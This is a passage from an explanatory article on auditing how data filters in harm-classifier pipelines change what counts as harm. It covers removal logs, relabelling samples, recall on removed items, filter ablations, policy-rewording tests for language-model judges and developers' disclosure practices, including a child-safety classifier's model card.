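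The framework evaluates a judge by the decisions its ratings lead to. Decision consistency is the share of items for which the judge's ratings and the human ratings lead to the same decision, to allow or to block, at a chosen cut-off. Prevalence bias is the share of items the judge's ratings mark harmful minus the share the human ratings mark harmful. A team needs both measures because a judge that wrongly flags 10 messages out of 100 and wrongly passes another 10 has no prevalence bias, but its decision consistency is only 80%.

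Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate toxicity on the Civil Comments dataset. The model that common validation methods would select as a judge performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected by accounting for multiple defensible ratings. This is partly because people and judge models may resolve ambiguous cases differently when forced to choose one rating. But the researchers' framework assumes that all raters make mistakes at the same rate and resolve ambiguous cases in the same way. That may not hold for harm, since people from the group a message is about might choose "harmful" more often when in doubt.

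A team can use this idea without the full framework by offering a third answer, such as "the policy supports either", and telling annotators to choose it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

### Logging and comparing removals

To find out whether a pipeline has changed what counts as harm, a team has to examine what its filters removed. The audit has seven steps:

1. Log every deletion and relabelling, with its reason.
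2. Compare removal rates by topic, group, dialect and agreement level.
3. Relabel a random sample of the removed items under the written policy.
4. Test the classifier on that sample.
5. Retrain the classifier with one filter switched off.
6. Reword the policy and count the verdicts that change.
7. Publish the results.

Logging has to start before the first filter runs, because a team can't reconstruct later what a blocklist removed. The team should also set aside its test items before filtering. It can then run the filters on them and mark which ones would be removed, without deleting any.

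The log entry for a question about an old letter might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | 48213, asks about a slur in a letter |
| Votes | 3 safe, 2 harmful, with annotator numbers |
| Label before filtering | Safe |
| Step | Language-model judge, prompt version 4 |
| Action | Deleted |
| Reason | Judge said "harmful", label said "safe" |
| Relevant policy sentence | None |

A reason such as "low quality" is too vague because it could mean that the label was wrong, the annotators disagreed or the text was unreadable. The last field, for the relevant policy sentence, is useful even when it is empty. If hundreds of deleted items have no relevant policy sentence, the filter has been settling questions that the policy left open.

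The team can then compare removal rates. Suppose it set aside 10,000 test items and its filters marked 1,500 of them for removal:

| Kind of message | Items | Removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a slur to discuss it | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Uses a slur as an insult | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| African American English, no slur | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Sex education or medical advice | 500 | 150 | 30% |
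| Everything else | 8,000 | 900 | 11% |

The overall rate of 15% doesn't show that the filter removed most messages discussing a slur but kept most insults containing one. A classifier trained on similar data would have little basis for distinguishing the two.

Differences in annotator agreement can help explain such gaps. Suppose the filters remove 5% of unanimously labelled messages and 55% of split ones, whatever the dialect. If annotators split on half of the messages in African American English but only one in eight of the others, the removal rates would be 30% and 11%. In that case, the team should find out why annotators split so often on the dialect, and whether enough of them speak it. If removal rates still differ between messages with the same level of agreement, the filters may be reacting to the dialect.

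### Relabelling and testing the removed items

Removal rates show where the filters acted, but not whether the removals were correct. To check that, annotators have to relabel a sample of the removed items under the written policy. The sample must be random, because picking out odd-looking deletions would exaggerate the problem. Annotators shouldn't see the old labels or the filter's reason for removing each item.

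It also helps to mix in some items that the filters kept, without telling the annotators which are which. In the recheck of Civil Comments, annotators disputed about a fifth of the labels that the program had not flagged. If the new annotators dispute kept and removed labels equally often, they may be reading the policy differently than the original annotators did.

A language model can do some of this work, as long as it isn't the model that filtered the data. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that evaluation by language models can add uncertainty when it isn't anchored to human judgement or the task itself. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes one way to combine model and human judgement, in which models grade Claude's safety evaluations and people review them as an additional check.

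Suppose the team now tests its classifier on the 10,000 items it set aside. The filters kept 8,500 of them, of which 20% are harmful, and the classifier catches 92% of those. The team relabels a random 300 of the 1,500 removed items. Annotators mark 120 of them harmful, or 40%, and the classifier catches 54 of the 120, or 45%. Scaled up to all 1,500 removed items, the results are:

| | Items | Harmful | Caught | Missed | Recall |
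|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8,500 | 1,700 | 1,564 | 136 | 0.92 |
| Removed | 1,500 | 600 | 270 | 330 | 0.45 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,300 | 1,834 | 466 | 0.80 |

An ordinary test on the filtered data would give a recall of 0.92, but recall on the original data is about 0.80. The filter removed 15% of the data, and those items account for 71% of the harm that the classifier misses.

A sample of 300 is large enough to establish this. The 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n items is roughly

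1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The estimate that 40% of removed items are labelled harmful has a margin of error of 5.5 percentage points either way. The margin for the 45% recall is about 9 points, because only 120 of the sampled items are harmful. If the figures for the kept items are exact, overall recall has a margin of less than 3 points and lies between about 77% and 82%.

The 300-item sample is too small to support conclusions about particular groups. About 30 items would be in African American English, and an estimate of 40% from 30 items has a margin of error of 18 points. A team that cares about a small group should sample more messages from that group, then weight them to their true proportion when calculating overall recall.

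Disputed items can affect the result more than sampling error does. Suppose annotators can also answer "the policy supports either", and they mark 70 of the 300 items as plainly harmful and 100 as defensible either way. The classifier flags 45 of the 70 and 18 of the 100. Overall recall is 0.87 if only the plainly harmful items count as harm, and 0.74 if the disputed items count too. The team should report both figures. Both are below the ordinary test's 0.92, so the classifier misses more harm than that test indicates.

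Recall also depends on the mix of messages, and users may not send the same mix that the team collected. Recall would be about 0.88 if the kinds of message that the filters removed made up 5% of real traffic, and 0.70 if they made up 30%. Yu and colleagues propose a similar adjustment for chatbot benchmarks. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a chatbot fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. After the adjustment, the estimated rates of unrefused requests were about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate. The adjustment doesn't account for severity, though, and a failure on self-harm may matter more than one on hate even if it is rarer.

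The team should check the same sample for false alarms. If the classifier flags 3% of the safe items that the filters kept but 30% of the 180 safe items in the relabelled sample, the filters have also hidden how often it blocks harmless questions.

### Retraining with one filter switched off

Low recall on the removed items doesn't prove that the filters caused it. Annotators often disagree about messages that are hard to judge, and the classifier might have missed those messages whatever its training data. To check whether a filter caused the low recall, the team can retrain the model with that filter switched off and test both versions on the same unfiltered items.

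If recall on the removed items rises from 0.45 to 0.70 without more false alarms, the filter had been removing useful training examples. If recall rises only to 0.48, the classifier has caught about four more of the 120 harmful items, which could easily be luck. Training each version several times shows how much the result varies by chance.

Switching off a filter also adds data and changes the class balance, and either could raise recall. To control for the amount of data, the team can train another version after randomly deleting as many items as the filter removes. To control for the balance, it can adjust each version's threshold until all of them wrongly flag the same share of safe messages. If the gain in recall disappears at equal false-alarm rates, the filter mainly moved the threshold, and changing the threshold is an easier fix than changing the data.

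In the worked example, 74% of harmful items and 88% of safe ones survive. If the training data lost items at the same rates and every kind of message were equally affected, the threshold would rise from 50% to about 54%. A shift this small probably can't explain a recall of 0.45. The more likely causes are missing kinds of message or messages that are hard to classify.

Testing filters one at a time can miss a problem when the filters overlap. If a blocklist and a unanimity rule both remove most messages that quote slurs, neither seems to matter when it is switched off alone, because the other still removes most of those messages. The team should also train a version with all the filters off. If that costs too much, it can run the comparison on a smaller model, though smaller models may depend more on seeing examples of every kind.

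Ifeng's account of self-assessment describes a related experiment in which Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed between 80% and more than 90%. A large general model evidently has enough general information about fraud to recognise it without those examples. It might do less well on a disputed category such as quoted slurs, where the correct label depends on the particular policy.

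### Rewording the policy and counting flips

If a language-model judge labels or filters the data, the team should test its prompt as part of the pipeline. The team can reword the policy without changing its meaning and count how many verdicts flip beyond the judge's normal variation, as Weng and colleagues did.

When the judge decides which items stay in the dataset, each changed verdict adds or removes an item. If the excess is 4%, the wording of the policy determines whether about 400 of every 10,000 items stay. Weng and colleagues decided before their experiment that an excess above 5% would matter in practice. A team should set its own limit by looking at which items' verdicts change, because 1% of all items could include most of the questions about old letters.

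The test takes little compute. Weng and colleagues used eight judge calls per item, three with the original policy and one for each of five rewrites, so 300 items need 2,400 calls. Checking that the rewrites keep the policy's meaning takes more work. The three people who checked them sent back about 3% of the supposedly equivalent rewrites for another attempt. The released software can automatically check only basic properties, such as length and the presence of verdict words.

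The team should also record which way the labels flip. If the flips are evenly balanced, rewording mostly adds noise. If nearly all go from harmful to safe, an edit meant to tidy the prompt would make the next classifier more lenient.

### What the results point to

Each test leaves several explanations open, so the team has to read the results together:

| Results | Likely explanation | Response |
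|---|---|---|
| Relabelling confirms that most removed labels were wrong | The filter removes errors | Keep the filter |
| Most removed labels were right, and one kind of message lost far more than others | The filter removes a judgement about harm | Restore the items |
| The new annotators also disagree, or say the policy supports either label | The policy doesn't settle the case | Ask the policy's owner to decide |
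| Recall on removed items rises when the filter is off, with equal false alarms | The classifier lacked examples | Restore or collect them |
| Recall rises only because the classifier flags more of everything | The threshold moved | Adjust the threshold |
| Recall stays low with all filters off | The messages are hard, or the labels are inconsistent | Check the labels, then try a stronger model |
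| Verdicts flip after equivalent rewording | Data selection depends on the prompt's wording | Fix the prompt version and review the flipped items |

A filter can produce more than one of these patterns. It might remove mostly spam among ordinary messages but mostly sincere objections among messages that quote slurs. The team could then keep the filter for ordinary messages and have people review the ones that quote slurs.

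The audit can't determine where the line between harmful and harmless should be. Relabelling replaces the filter's decisions with the judgments of particular people applying a particular policy, and a different group might have marked 30% or 50% of the removed items harmful. If the policy supports either reading, collecting more labels will measure the disagreement more precisely but won't resolve it. Somebody also has to decide how many harmless questions the classifier may block to catch one more threat.

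The team also can't examine messages that never reached its log. If it starts from a public dataset whose makers had already applied a blocklist, the missing pages won't appear among the team's removals, and the team's records will look complete. The audit report should name these gaps. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 34% included an explicit statement of which risks they didn't cover.

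### What developers disclose

A published audit should give the policy version, each filter's threshold, the number of items removed at each step, and the removal rates for each kind of message. It should also report recall separately for kept and removed items, with margins of error. Benchmark articles often omit such margins. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

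Weng and colleagues propose a standard report for language-model judges, called a Judge Card. It lists the Policy Invariance Score and its components, the required answer format, how the software read the answers, how many times each prompt ran, the exact model version and the audit date. These details matter because a judge's score can depend heavily on how the audit treats malformed answers, as it did for Gemini 3 Flash.

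Weng and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on real policies with hundreds of clauses. A Judge Card also covers only the judge. A judge could have a perfect score even if a blocklist earlier in the pipeline removed every message that quotes a slur, so a team would need to publish its removal counts alongside the card.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting tests of an AI model's safety, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on tests that someone built. It defines safety evaluations to include both openly harmful requests and innocent ones with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. Annotators are likely to disagree more about the drug question than about an openly harmful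 request, so a filter that keeps only items they agree on could leave a test that covers openly harmful requests well but innocent, high-risk ones poorly.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a model for detecting images of child sexual abuse, along with an unusually detailed model card. The card (OpenAI, 2026) has separate sections on definitions, data handling, dataset composition, duplicate removal, performance across demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that such detail is rare because platforms have relied on a handful of opaque classifiers for this task and companies fear that publishing weaknesses will bring criticism or legal liability.

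The card defines the classifier's categories, so outsiders can compare those definitions with their own rules. It also explains where the data came from. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American non-profit, to train and test the model on access-controlled material from past cases. Data from past cases can't include kinds of abuse that investigators have never identified, and a test set from the same source wouldn't reveal that gap.

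A single recall figure is not enough because recall can differ between demographic groups. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and call on it to investigate the causes. They also caution that American racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the tags are only a rough guide to which images are hard for the classifier to detect.

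The gap could have arisen because the training data contained few images of Black children, because labels were less accurate for them, or because the model learned less from the images it had. Filtering could also have contributed, for example if removing duplicates or unclear images affected some groups more than others. Removal counts for each group would help test that explanation, and the team could publish them without revealing any images.

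Relabelling removed items in public is harder when they are illegal, private or dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that could help. The company has begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. The arrangement covers frontier model risks, not data filtering, but an evaluator with similar access and the legal authority to see the material could draw the random sample, relabel it and publish the recall.
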